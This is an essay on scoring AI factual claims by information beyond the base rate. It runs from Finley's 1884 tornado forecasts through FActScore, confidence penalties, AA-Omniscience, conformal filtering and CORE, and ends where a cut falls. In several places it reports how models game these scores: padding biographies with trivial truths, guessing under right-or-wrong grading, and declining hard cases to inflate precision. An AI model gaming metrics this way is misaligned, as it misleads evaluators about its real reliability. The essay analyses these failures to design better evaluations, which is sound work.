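# Scoring AI claims by how much they tell us beyond the base rate

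## How a correct statement can tell us nothing

People usually score AI systems by how often they are right, counting the true statements in an answer, the messages a monitoring system sorts correctly, or the forecasts that come true. These counts mislead when most of the true things a system could say were almost certain beforehand. The system can then be right nearly all the time and leave its users knowing no more than before. Researchers have proposed several remedies but disagree about them, partly because they disagree about what makes a correct statement worth having.

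The difficulty is older than computers. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, tried forecasting tornadoes. Usually twice a day, Finley marked each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favorable or unfavorable to tornadoes, and in July he published how often he had been right. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results in one table:

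| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a person who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

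Finley's forecasts did carry information. Gilbert himself found the results encouraging, in a passage reprinted in Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, and the table supports this view. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts, compared with 1.8% of all 2,803 forecasts, so a tornado was about fifteen times as likely as average when he predicted one. His "no tornado" forecasts were informative too, because a tornado followed only 0.9% of them, half the 1.8% that would apply if he had said "no tornado" every time.

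Accuracy doesn't reflect this because even if the chance of a tornado is 28% after a warning, compared with 1.8% overall, the warning is still wrong more often than right. Had Finley changed his 100 warnings to "no tornado", he would have lost 28 correct calls and gained 72, raising his total from 2,708 to 2,752. Gilbert argued that Finley had treated the two calls as equally difficult, when "no tornado" was nearly always safe. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle thought Finley shouldn't have averaged such different predictions at all. Both men devised scores that subtract the successes expected by chance, and forecasters still use them.

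### The same trick in AI output

An AI system that writes biographies can do what Gilbert's imaginary forecaster did. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular test of such biographies. The test breaks an answer into short statements with one piece of information each, checks each one against Wikipedia, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Every statement counts the same, whether it gives the year a person won a prize or only says that the person exists. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the test, keeps this equal weighting.

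Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, noticed the consequence: a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could write "Biden is a human" ten times and get a perfect score. A less blatant version also works. Suppose an answer holds ten statements and Wikipedia supports six, for a score of 60%. Add ten variations on "X is a person" and the score becomes 16 out of 20, or 80%, with all four errors still in place. (Jiang and colleagues moved one model's biographies from 54% to 83% by training it to write obvious things.)

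The figures are more extreme for monitoring systems, because what they are meant to detect can be much rarer than Finley's tornadoes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A monitor that never flagged any message would therefore be right about 99.95% of the time, yet it would miss all of the roughly 500 messages in every million that contain these signs. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, but even if the true rate were ten times as high, the monitor would still be about 99.5% accurate.

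Forecasters of yes-or-no questions can do the same. Someone who says "no" to a hundred events that each have a 1% chance will be right about 99 times. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on such questions, about 73% of all questions have ended in "no". In April 2026, the artist and engineer Sterling Crispin released a bot that bets only on "no". It loses money, according to Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*. Other traders can look up the 73%, and prices already reflect it. If a "no" contract that pays $1 costs $0.75 and wins 73.3% of the time, the buyer loses 1.7 cents per contract on average. Crispin set the bot to buy only at $0.65 or less, though a price that low may mean traders have some reason to expect a "yes".

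Counting correct predictions would have hidden the loss. Researchers still score AI forecasts this way. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) criticizes several recent studies that asked language models for predictions without probabilities and counted how many came true.

### Terms, with a small sum for each

A *claim* is a single statement that is either true or false, on its own or within a longer text. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied averaged 34.7 claims in 7.9 sentences, or 4.4 per sentence. *Factual precision* is the share of an answer's claims that a source supports. In the example above, padding raised it from 6/10 = 60% to 16/20 = 80%.

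The *base rate* is how often a given kind of event happens, or a given kind of claim turns out true, before anyone looks at the evidence in the particular case. For Finley's tornadoes it was 51/2,803, or 1.8%. The *baseline probability*, written q, is the probability of a specific claim before the AI made it. It can equal the base rate, or it can come from a market price, another model or what the reader knows. The meteorologist H. A. Hazen illustrated the difference in 1887 by separating the risk of a tornado on any day of the year from the risk on some 50 especially dangerous days. If all the tornadoes in a district fell on 50 such days, q on one of them would be 7.3 times the year-round rate (365/50).

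The *belief*, written p, is the probability that the AI gives to the claim. Finley didn't give probabilities, but 28% of his tornado warnings came true, so an honest probability for them would have been p = 0.28, compared with q = 0.018. A forecaster adds information when p differs from q for good reason.

*Surprisal* is the information in a true claim. It equals −log₂ q, where q is the probability the claim had beforehand. It is measured in bits, and one bit is what a person learns from the result of a fair coin toss. A true claim with q = 0.999 carries 0.0014 bits. One with q = 1/1,024 carries 10 bits, as much as nearly 7,000 independent true claims with q = 0.999. With the base rate as q, a correct "tornado" forecast from Finley carried 5.8 bits and a correct "no tornado" forecast carried 0.026. Repeating a claim that a reader has already accepted adds no information, because its q is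 then 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

Surprisal suits claims stated without a probability. Systems that state probabilities are usually scored in one of two other ways. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.28 scores (0.28 − 1)² = 0.52 if the tornado comes and 0.28² = 0.08 if it does not. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and higher is better. In base 2, a forecast of 0.28 scores −1.8 if the tornado comes and −0.5 if it does not. Forecasting the base rate of 0.018 would have scored −5.8 and −0.03 in the same two cases.

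Both are *proper scoring rules*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For someone who believes p = 0.28, reporting 0.28 gives an expected Brier score of 0.28 × 0.52 + 0.72 × 0.08, or about 0.20. The score worsens to 0.25 if they report 0.5 and to 0.28 if they report 0. Accuracy gives them no reason to prefer reporting 0.28 to 0.001, because it counts every report below one half as a "no".

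A proper score therefore removes the reward for suppressing a warning, but it still gives credit for knowing the base rate. If we use hindsight to convert Finley's calls into probabilities, 0.28 for each warning and 0.009 for each "no tornado", his Brier score is 0.0153. A forecast of 0.018 every time would have scored 0.0179. Finley now comes out ahead, as he should, but both scores look close to the perfect score of 0. A reader who saw only the 0.0179 would not guess that the forecaster had ignored the weather.

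The same thing happens on questions that are much less lopsided. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) scored language models on resolved Polymarket questions, giving them only the wording of each question. On about 1,500 questions that closed from the end of June 2025 onward, a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes scored 0.216, and four Claude models released in 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. More than half of a 0.19 model's lead over that score was available to anyone who knew the share of "yes" outcomes, so the lead can overstate how much the model learned about the individual questions.

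### Certain already, vague, or beside the question

Suppose someone asks an AI system when Finley began issuing tornado forecasts. The answer is March 1884. "Finley was a person" is true, but it was already certain. "In the nineteenth century" is also true, but it is so vague that it leaves 1,200 possible months. "Finley served in the Signal Corps" is true, exact and may be new to the person who asked, but it doesn't answer the question.

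Murphy recounts that meteorologists had complained about all of these faults by 1892. Hazen refused to count "certainties" as proper forecasts. H. H. Clayton objected that the usual percentages ignored how vague or definite a prediction was. He saw that forecasters might like it that way because a more specific forecast is generally more valuable but less often right. Nichols argued that the worth of a series of predictions depends on the importance of what was predicted, and that a weather service should judge itself by its value to the community.

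No single correction handles all three. Surprisal handles claims that were already certain well, because it scores them near zero. It handles vagueness only in part. Vague claims tend to have a high q and so carry few bits, but "in the nineteenth century" may carry a bit or two for a reader who has never heard of Finley, and it is still useless to one who needs the month. The formula does not include relevance. The exact result of ten coin tosses has a q of 1/1,024 and carries 10 bits, whatever the question was.

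Min and colleagues let human annotators mark a claim as irrelevant to the prompt, which lowered the answer's score. This penalizes an unrelated fact that a search engine has retrieved, but not "Biden is a human", which is relevant to a biography of Biden.

The remedy people favor depends a good deal on which of these faults worries them. Some would score only correctness and use other tests to catch dull or unhelpful truths. Some would score information, giving a true claim more credit the less probable it was beforehand. Others would score specificity and importance, giving credit to claims that narrow down the answer to a question somebody needs answered. Many forecasters, following Gilbert, score skill relative to a reference forecast that anyone could have made without effort, so a forecast that only matches the reference earns zero.

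## The case for scoring correctness alone

Some evaluators would answer Gilbert's objection by choosing questions more carefully while still scoring claims only as true or false. They can agree that "Biden is a human" is worthless, but they would blame whoever set a task in which it earns a point.

One argument for scoring correctness alone is that correctness is easier to measure than informativeness. Two evaluators who check the same claim will usually agree on whether it is true. Min and colleagues had two people label the same claims in a tenth of their biographies, and the pairs agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Informativeness depends on q, which varies from reader to reader. "Finley began forecasting in March 1884" carries about 10 bits for someone who knew only that it happened in the nineteenth century, and none for a historian of meteorology who already knew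 the date. An evaluator who scores informativeness therefore has to pick a reader, and any developer whose model does badly can object to the choice.

A false statement can also do more harm than an obvious truth, which only wastes a few seconds. An error about a drug dose or a court ruling can do real damage, and a reader who can't tell which statement is false has to check them all.

The most important argument, though, is that the evaluator can choose a fixed set of hard questions. They have to be hard because Finley's questions were fixed too, and nearly all had the same easy answer. If a test asks for the month in which Finley began, neither "Finley was a person" nor "in the nineteenth century" gets credit. If every model answers the same questions, subtracting the same baseline from every score doesn't change the models' ranking, so evaluators can compare them without agreeing on q.

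### Checking a long answer claim by claim

*FActScore*, the biography test from 2023, shows how far simple checking can go when the answers are long. Min and colleagues took 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI for a biography of each. They scored the results in four steps:

1. They set aside the answers in which a model declined to write a biography.
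2. InstructGPT split each remaining answer into claims, and human annotators corrected the split.
3. Other annotators marked a claim as irrelevant, or looked it up in English Wikipedia and marked it as supported or not supported.
4. They averaged the factual precision of each model's answers to get its score.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated the check. A program retrieves Wikipedia passages, and a language model judges whether they support the claim. The best automatic variant for each system came within two points of the human score. The three systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

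"Supported by Wikipedia" is not quite the same as "true". Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that ten were not plain factual errors. Five were matters of opinion, three were annotator mistakes, one was irrelevant and one came from an inconsistency in Wikipedia. Biographies are also a favorable case. Min and colleagues chose them because the claims are specific and the source is rarely inconsistent, and they warn that the method does not suit debatable claims.

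They also conceded that the score measures precision but not how much a model leaves out. Step 1 drops refusals from the average, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the time and InstructGPT 0.5%. If refusals counted as zero, ChatGPT's score would fall to 50.0%, and its lead over InstructGPT would shrink from about 16 points to about 8.

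Writing less can also raise a model's score, because the models made more errors later in their answers. Even when it doesn't, the score doesn't reflect how much a model wrote. Two open models of the same size, Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B, had similar factual precision, but Vicuna wrote 51 claims per biography and Alpaca 17. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded. They recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score. This is sensible, but readers then have three numbers and no rule for weighing them against each other.

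### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

With fixed questions, a model can't pad its answers or skip the hard people without losing points, but it can still guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual grading encourages guessing. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model thinks its best guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it guesses and 0 if it declines, so to maximize its score it should guess however small p is.

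Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 3,650 people about whom the model knows nothing. A model that names dates at random will score about 10 points and give about 3,640 false birthdays. A model that admits its ignorance every time will score 0 and rank below it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth gives "I don't know" partial credit at most. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

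Nothing here counts against scoring correctness as such. The trouble is that a two-way grade puts a false answer level with an honest refusal. Kalai and colleagues would fix this by adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The penalty looks odd until one works out what a model with belief p should expect from answering:

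expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, which is just p > t. So the model gains from answering exactly when its belief exceeds the stated target. For a model that is 80% sure, the sums are:

| Target t | Penalty for an error | Expected score from answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
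| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. This must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 goes with t = 2/3.)

Exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also argue that the instructions should state the confidence target, and that the big mainstream benchmarks should adopt this scoring, not just specialist hallucination tests. If the target is hidden, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others. Stating it lets a single model adjust to all of them.

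Confidence targets are also closely related to the Brier score. Multiplying the points by 1 − t gives a right answer 1 − t and a wrong one −t. If the model states a confidence of p and counts as answering whenever t is below p, its average score over every t from 0 to 1 is p − p²/2 when it is right and −p²/2 when it is wrong. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − p)² and −p², which is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this average as a training reward. A single fixed penalty tests much less because, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out, it corresponds to only one threshold.

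Somebody still has to choose t. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm from an error, but that this varies too much between problems, applications and users to be practical. They would accept somewhat arbitrary targets as long as the instructions include them. Their version of the view therefore requires a contested penalty instead of a contested prior. That seems better, because a model can be given the penalty in its instructions but usually has no information about what each reader already believes.

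### A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark on these lines. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an AI agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, each with one short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, while "25" is only partially correct and earns nothing, so vagueness doesn't pay. Models work from memory, under an instruction to answer only if confident. The score is

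100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. But as Jackson and colleagues describe it, the instruction to the model doesn't include this number.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it answered 81% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining. That is about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, which gave it a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but led with a score of 4.8 because it declined more often. The penalty for wrong answers even puts Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% right and about 22% wrong, ahead of GPT-5, at about −6. Someone who checks every answer anyway might well prefer GPT-5.

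Jackson and colleagues admit that a model declining every question would score 0 and take fourth place. No model came close to doing this, and even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

Scores have risen considerably since then. In October 2026 the company released a harder version with 3,000 questions, after removing those that had become too easy to distinguish between models. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The gap between those figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or got partially right about 9%. So when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate of wrong answers in such cases, at 4%.

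The 4% is a *hallucination rate*, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. On its own, this rate has the same weakness as factual precision, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect 0%. A small model called LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%.

Combining the hallucination rate with accuracy can also penalize a model for learning. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined to answer. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its 12 wrong answers per 100 questions would now be 12 out of 20 failures instead of 12 out of 21, so its hallucination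 rate would rise from 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14 points. Its index score would fall slightly even though it knew more and made no new errors. The simple score of correct minus incorrect would rightly rise by one point.

An evaluator who removes easy questions is making a judgment about q. This resembles scoring individual claims by surprisal, except that the evaluator does it once, in advance, for everyone. Scoring correctness alone works on this benchmark largely because the evaluator has already considered which answers would be informative.

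### When the AI chooses its own claims

Kalai and colleagues suggest that their framework could treat an answer with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they add that it would be natural to consider how many there are. If a biography has 35 claims, each independently 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98³⁵, or 49%, so at a confidence threshold of t = 0.5 the model should decline to write it. If the model cuts the biography to ten claims, the chance rises to 82% and the answer is worth giving. The expected score therefore improves as the claims become fewer and safer. Scoring each claim separately removes this pressure to be brief, but lets the model pad its answer.

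*Conformal factuality filtering*, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced in 2024, is designed almost entirely for correctness. It deletes claims from a finished answer until a statistical guarantee of correctness holds for the rest. A program splits the answer into claims and scores each one, for instance by how well the retrieved sources support it. The developer has already run the same program on calibration questions and labeled every claim in those answers true or false. For each calibration answer, the developer notes the highest score that any false claim received, because a cutoff just above it would have left only true claims.

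For a 95% guarantee with n calibration answers, the developer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. The developer then deletes every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above it. What remains has at least a 95% chance of containing no false claims, provided the new questions resemble the calibration questions. With 30 calibration answers, the position is 29.45, which rounds up to 30. The cutoff is therefore the highest score on the list, so how much of every later answer is kept depends on a single convincing false claim.

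An answer with no claims left after filtering contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested this effect on biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions. They gave the models reference texts containing the information they needed, so an empty answer was a failure of the system. They found that at high guarantee levels the filtered text was often empty or of little use. They conclude that the standard measures mainly reward the absence of incorrect content, which a system can achieve by returning nothing or by giving generic, noncommittal answers.

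The guarantee was also fragile. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims from a different model, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Replacing some of the true claims with plausible false ones lowered the share sharply. Adding similar falsehoods to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, put numbers on the cost with newer systems. They used 60 questions from each of three sets and let the model decide what to look up. With a 95% target, they got these results:

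| Model and question set | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Nonempty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 38.7% | 27.1% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21.0% | 11.8% | 91.5% |
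| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60.2% | 39.1% | 94.6% |

The samples are small, but the results are consistent with an earlier study by the same pair. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), between 4% and 31% of claims were kept at the 95% target.

Without the filter, 65.3% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions had every claim supported. With the filter, an evaluator who counts empty answers as successes would report a headline figure of about 98%, but blank answers account for 83 of those 98 points. The share of questions that received a non-empty, fully supported answer fell from 65.3% to about 15.4%.

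Whether the filter is worth using depends on how bad an error is, which Kalai and colleagues' penalties can represent. Here a blank counts as "I don't know" and any answer with an unsupported claim counts as wrong. At t = 0.5, the unfiltered answers score about 31 points per 100 questions and the filtered ones about 13. The two score the same at a penalty of about 1.5, or t = 0.6. At t = 0.9, the filtered answers score far better than the unfiltered ones but still slightly below zero, so the user would do as well with no answers. These scores also overstate the filter's value, because they give full credit to an answer that has lost most of its claims.

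A defender of correctness alone could reply that the problem is counting blank answers as successes, and Chen and colleagues propose a measure that excludes them. But an answer reduced to "Biden is a human" isn't blank, so it would still get full marks. To catch such answers, they had to add a test of whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the query. This test measures usefulness, and somebody has to decide how much information is enough.

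Scoring correctness alone is a good rule for hard questions that the evaluator has chosen in advance, as long as a wrong answer is worse than no answer. It fails when the AI picks its own claims, because the AI, rather than the evaluator, then decides what is worth saying.

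## The case for scoring information gained

Another remedy is to give more credit for a true claim the less probable it was beforehand. The evaluator then judges the difficulty of each claim rather than of a whole benchmark, so the method can work for a system that chooses its own claims.

### Two ways to measure what a claim rules out

Two philosophers gave this idea its classical form. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, imagine a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. There are 64 possible results. Each statement about the three people rules some of them out, and the more results it rules out, the more it says. If all 64 are equally likely, q is the share of results that the statement leaves open, and there are two natural measures of how much it says:

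content = 1 − q

information = −log₂ q

The second is the surprisal of the statement. Some examples show how the two differ:

| Statement | Results left open | Content | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The first person is female or male" | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| "The result is not this particular one" | 63 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| "The first person is female" | 32 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "The first is a young man and the second a young woman" | 4 | 0.94 | 4 |
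| A full description of all three people | 1 | 0.98 | 6 |

Content cannot exceed 1, so it barely distinguishes the last two statements. The credit for a fact also depends heavily on the order in which facts are given. For example, a reader might know only that Finley began forecasting in the nineteenth century. If an AI system gives the year and then the month, the year adds 0.99 to the content and the month adds 0.009. If it gives the month first, the month adds 0.92 and the year only 0.08. If we score information instead, the year adds 6.6 bits and the month adds 3.6 in either order.

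An evaluator has to divide an AI system's answer into claims before scoring it, and a strong practical argument for the logarithm is that the total score doesn't have to depend on how the answer is divided. If every claim counts equally, "March 1884" gets one point as a single claim but two if the month and year are counted separately. In bits it gets 10.2 either way, as long as the evaluator scores each piece given the pieces before it.

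Carnap and Bar-Hillel show that the information in two statements adds up exactly only when they are independent. In their example, there are 64 equally likely kinds of thing. One statement narrows the possibilities to 32 kinds and another narrows them to a different 32, with only one kind on both lists. Each statement alone carries 1 bit, but together they identify the kind and carry 6 bits. By contrast, the content of two statements together can never exceed the sum of their separate contents. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that no single measure satisfies all our intuitions about amounts of information, because those intuitions conflict.

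Their reader was also idealized as knowing all of logic and mathematics. For this reader, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, and neither does any theorem once the axioms are given. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that such statements could tell a real person a lot. An evaluator who wants to give an AI system credit for a proof therefore needs a q that reflects what some real reader expects, but it is hard to decide whose expectations to use.

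The best-known objection to both measures is that they rate a contradiction highest. "The first person is male and the first person is female" rules out all 64 results, so its content is 1 and its information is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel did not see this as a problem, because they were measuring how much a sentence asserts, whether or not it is true. They wrote that a contradiction "is too informative to be true". Other philosophers, including Luciano Floridi, hold that a message must be true to count as information.

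The objection is less serious than it looks for scoring AI systems, because the evaluator can check the claim first and give credit only if it is true. A contradiction then scores zero. With the tornado base rate as q, Finley's correct forecasts score 233 bits in total and Gilbert's imaginary forecaster scores 73. However, someone who forecast a tornado every time would score 295, because wrong claims aren't penalized.

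### Paying forecasters and classifiers

A forecaster who states probabilities can be charged for mistakes without a separate penalty. The statistician I. J. Good suggested a way to encourage accurate probability estimates in a 1951 lecture, which appeared in print in 1952 and again in a later collection as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*. The payment is

1 + log₂(probability given to what happened)

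This equals the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that probability to one half. A forecaster who gives 50% earns nothing, and one who is certain and right earns 1 bit. One who gives 1% to what happens loses 5.6 bits, and one who is certain and wrong loses an infinite number of bits.

The payment is the log score plus 1, and so a proper scoring rule. Noarov (2025) illustrates such payments with a company that buys rain forecasts from an expert. If the expert believes p and reports r, the expected payment is

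1 + p log₂ r + (1 − p) log₂(1 − r)

Its slope is proportional to p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = p.

However, Good's payment rewards forecasters for simply repeating the base rate. *A Bayesian Metric for Evaluating Machine Learning Algorithms* (Hope and Korb, 2004) demonstrates this with a lazy doctor. A disease affects 10% of a population, and the doctor, without examining anyone, says that every patient is 90% likely to be healthy. The average payment is 0.9 × (1 + log₂ 0.9) + 0.1 × (1 + log₂ 0.1) = 0.531 bits per patient, more than half of what a perfect diagnostician would earn. This happens because the payment is zero for a forecast of 50%, which represents ignorance only when both outcomes are equally likely. The problem is worse for Finley's tornadoes, where anyone who forecast 1.8% every time would have earned 0.87 bits per forecast out of a possible 1.

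The obvious repair is to divide by the baseline probability of the outcome instead of by one half. For a yes-or-no forecast, the score becomes

log₂(probability given to what happened / baseline probability of what happened)

The lazy doctor now scores zero. Honest reporting is still the best strategy, because the baseline is fixed before the forecaster speaks and can't change which report is best. If we assign Finley's forecasts the probabilities calculated in hindsight from his record, 28% for a warning and 0.9% otherwise, he would score 91 bits. A perfect forecaster would score 368. Finley therefore supplied about a quarter of the available information, which seems a much fairer summary of his work than an accuracy of 96.6%.

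Kononenko and Bratko (1991) tried to correct for the baseline before Hope and Korb did. Their paper, *Information-Based Evaluation Criterion for Classifier's Performance*, made Gilbert's complaint about the accuracy of classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. Their score depends on the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If the classifier raised that probability from the baseline q to p, the score is log₂ p − log₂ q. If the classifier lowered it, the score is log₂(1 − q) − log₂(1 − p), which is negative.

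The lazy doctor earns zero here too. But Hope and Korb object that a prediction made with complete certainty gains exactly as much when it is right as it loses when it is wrong, whereas information theory makes the penalty for misplaced certainty infinite. The score also penalizes honesty. Suppose a doctor examines a patient and believes the chance of disease is 28%, compared with the usual 10%. Reporting 28% gives an expected score of −0.65 bits, while reporting 0% gives +0.07. With two classes, the best report is always 0% when the belief is below one half and 100% when it is above, so the score brings back the incentive to suppress warnings that makes accuracy so misleading. It is still in circulation. OpenML's online list of evaluation measures includes it as *kononenko_bratko_information_score* and describes it as eliminating the influence of prior probabilities, which it does, but in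 a way that discourages doctors from reporting what they believe.

With the corrected ratio, the doctor expects 0.18 bits from reporting 28% and an infinite loss from reporting 0%. Hope and Korb extended the ratio to any number of classes by averaging over all of them, and used it to compare four learning programs on artificial data. On the hardest type of data, all four averaged below zero after 50 training examples, one only slightly. The programs would have done at least as well by reporting only how common each class was. After 5,000 examples, all four were above zero.

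### How CORE chooses which claims to check

A biography written by a language model is harder to score this way. Its claims don't come with probabilities, and no table gives the base rate of being a Signal Corps sergeant. CORE, a method that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a language model to estimate the missing base rate, q. After a test such as *FActScore* splits an answer into claims, CORE selects some of them, and the usual checker looks up only those.

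The evaluator begins by listing "bleached" claims, which are very likely to be true of any subject in the domain. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues used nine templates. According to these, the subject is a person, breathes, exists, is a name, is unique, is famous, has some abilities, is known to somebody and is a star. An evaluator can write such a list by hand or ask a language model for one. The weight of a claim is then

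weight = −log P(claim given the bleached claims)

This is surprisal for a reader who knows only the list. To estimate P, Jiang and colleagues trained a model called RoBERTa to judge how probable one sentence is given another. Such models work best on short sentences, so the program compares the claim with each bleached claim separately and keeps the lowest weight. A second model checks whether the claim follows from a bleached claim. If it does, the program caps the claim's weight at zero. The formula printed in the appendix reverses this cap, which must be a mistake. The program also subtracts a tiny amount from every weight, so these trivial claims get negative weights.

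An *integer programme*, a standard method for finding the best set of yes-or-no choices, then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight under two conditions. No chosen claim may follow from another, and at least a fixed share of the chosen claims must follow from the sentences they came from. The second condition is there because the splitting program sometimes gets a claim wrong.

Suppose a model writes a short biography of Finley that yields the four claims below. The probabilities are invented.

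| Claim | True? | P given the list | Weight (bits) | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley was a person | Yes | 1 | 0 | No, it follows from the list |
| Finley served in the US Army | Yes | 1/64 | 6 | No, it follows from the next claim |
| Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps | Yes | 1/4,096 | 12 | Yes |
| Finley began forecasting tornadoes in 1886 | No | 1/65,536 | 16 | Yes |

*FActScore* would give this biography 75%. CORE gives it 50%, since one of the two surviving claims is true. Adding ten rewordings of the claim that Finley was a person would raise the *FActScore* to 13 out of 14, or 93%, and leave the CORE score at 50%.

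The weights matter for the second and third claims. If all claims had equal weight, the programme could keep either one, and might well check only that Finley served in the army. Jiang and colleagues give a similar example about the astronaut Michael Collins, in which equal weights could reduce "the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" to "a pilot".

Compound claims need more care. Sometimes the splitting program lists both a compound claim and its parts. Since each part follows from the compound, CORE has to keep either the compound or the parts. It keeps the compound when

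P(compound) < P(first part) × P(second part)

CORE keeps the compound when its parts are less likely to be true together than they would be if they were independent. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that has no information about how a coin landed and outputs two claims, that it landed heads and that it landed tails. Each claim carries 1 bit. The compound, "heads and tails", is practically impossible, so it carries far more than 2 bits and CORE keeps it. The checker then rejects it, and the score is 0%. Equal weights would have kept the two parts and given the model 50% for listing every possibility. Philosophers dislike the enormous value that Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure gives contradictions, but here that value keeps the model from getting credit for it.

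CORE does the opposite when the parts of a claim tend to go together. If each skill in "He has excellent communication and interpersonal skills" has a probability of 0.4 and both together have a probability of 0.3, the parts carry 1.3 bits each, or 2.6 in total. The compound carries only 1.7, so CORE keeps the parts.

However, the protection against listing alternatives depends on the splitter. If it produces only "heads" and "tails", CORE has no compound claim to choose. *FActScore*'s splitter is meant to produce statements that each contain one piece of information, so this could happen often.

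### What happened to the padded biographies

To test CORE, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, and GPT-2, which was already very old and weak, to write trivial or repetitive biographies in response to the ordinary prompt. They wrote a few examples by hand, had Mistral produce more like them, and trained both models on the results. A trivial biography of the actor Song Kang might say that he has a name and is mortal. A repetitive one might say in about twenty different ways that he graduated from Konkuk University.

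These are the scores for biographies:

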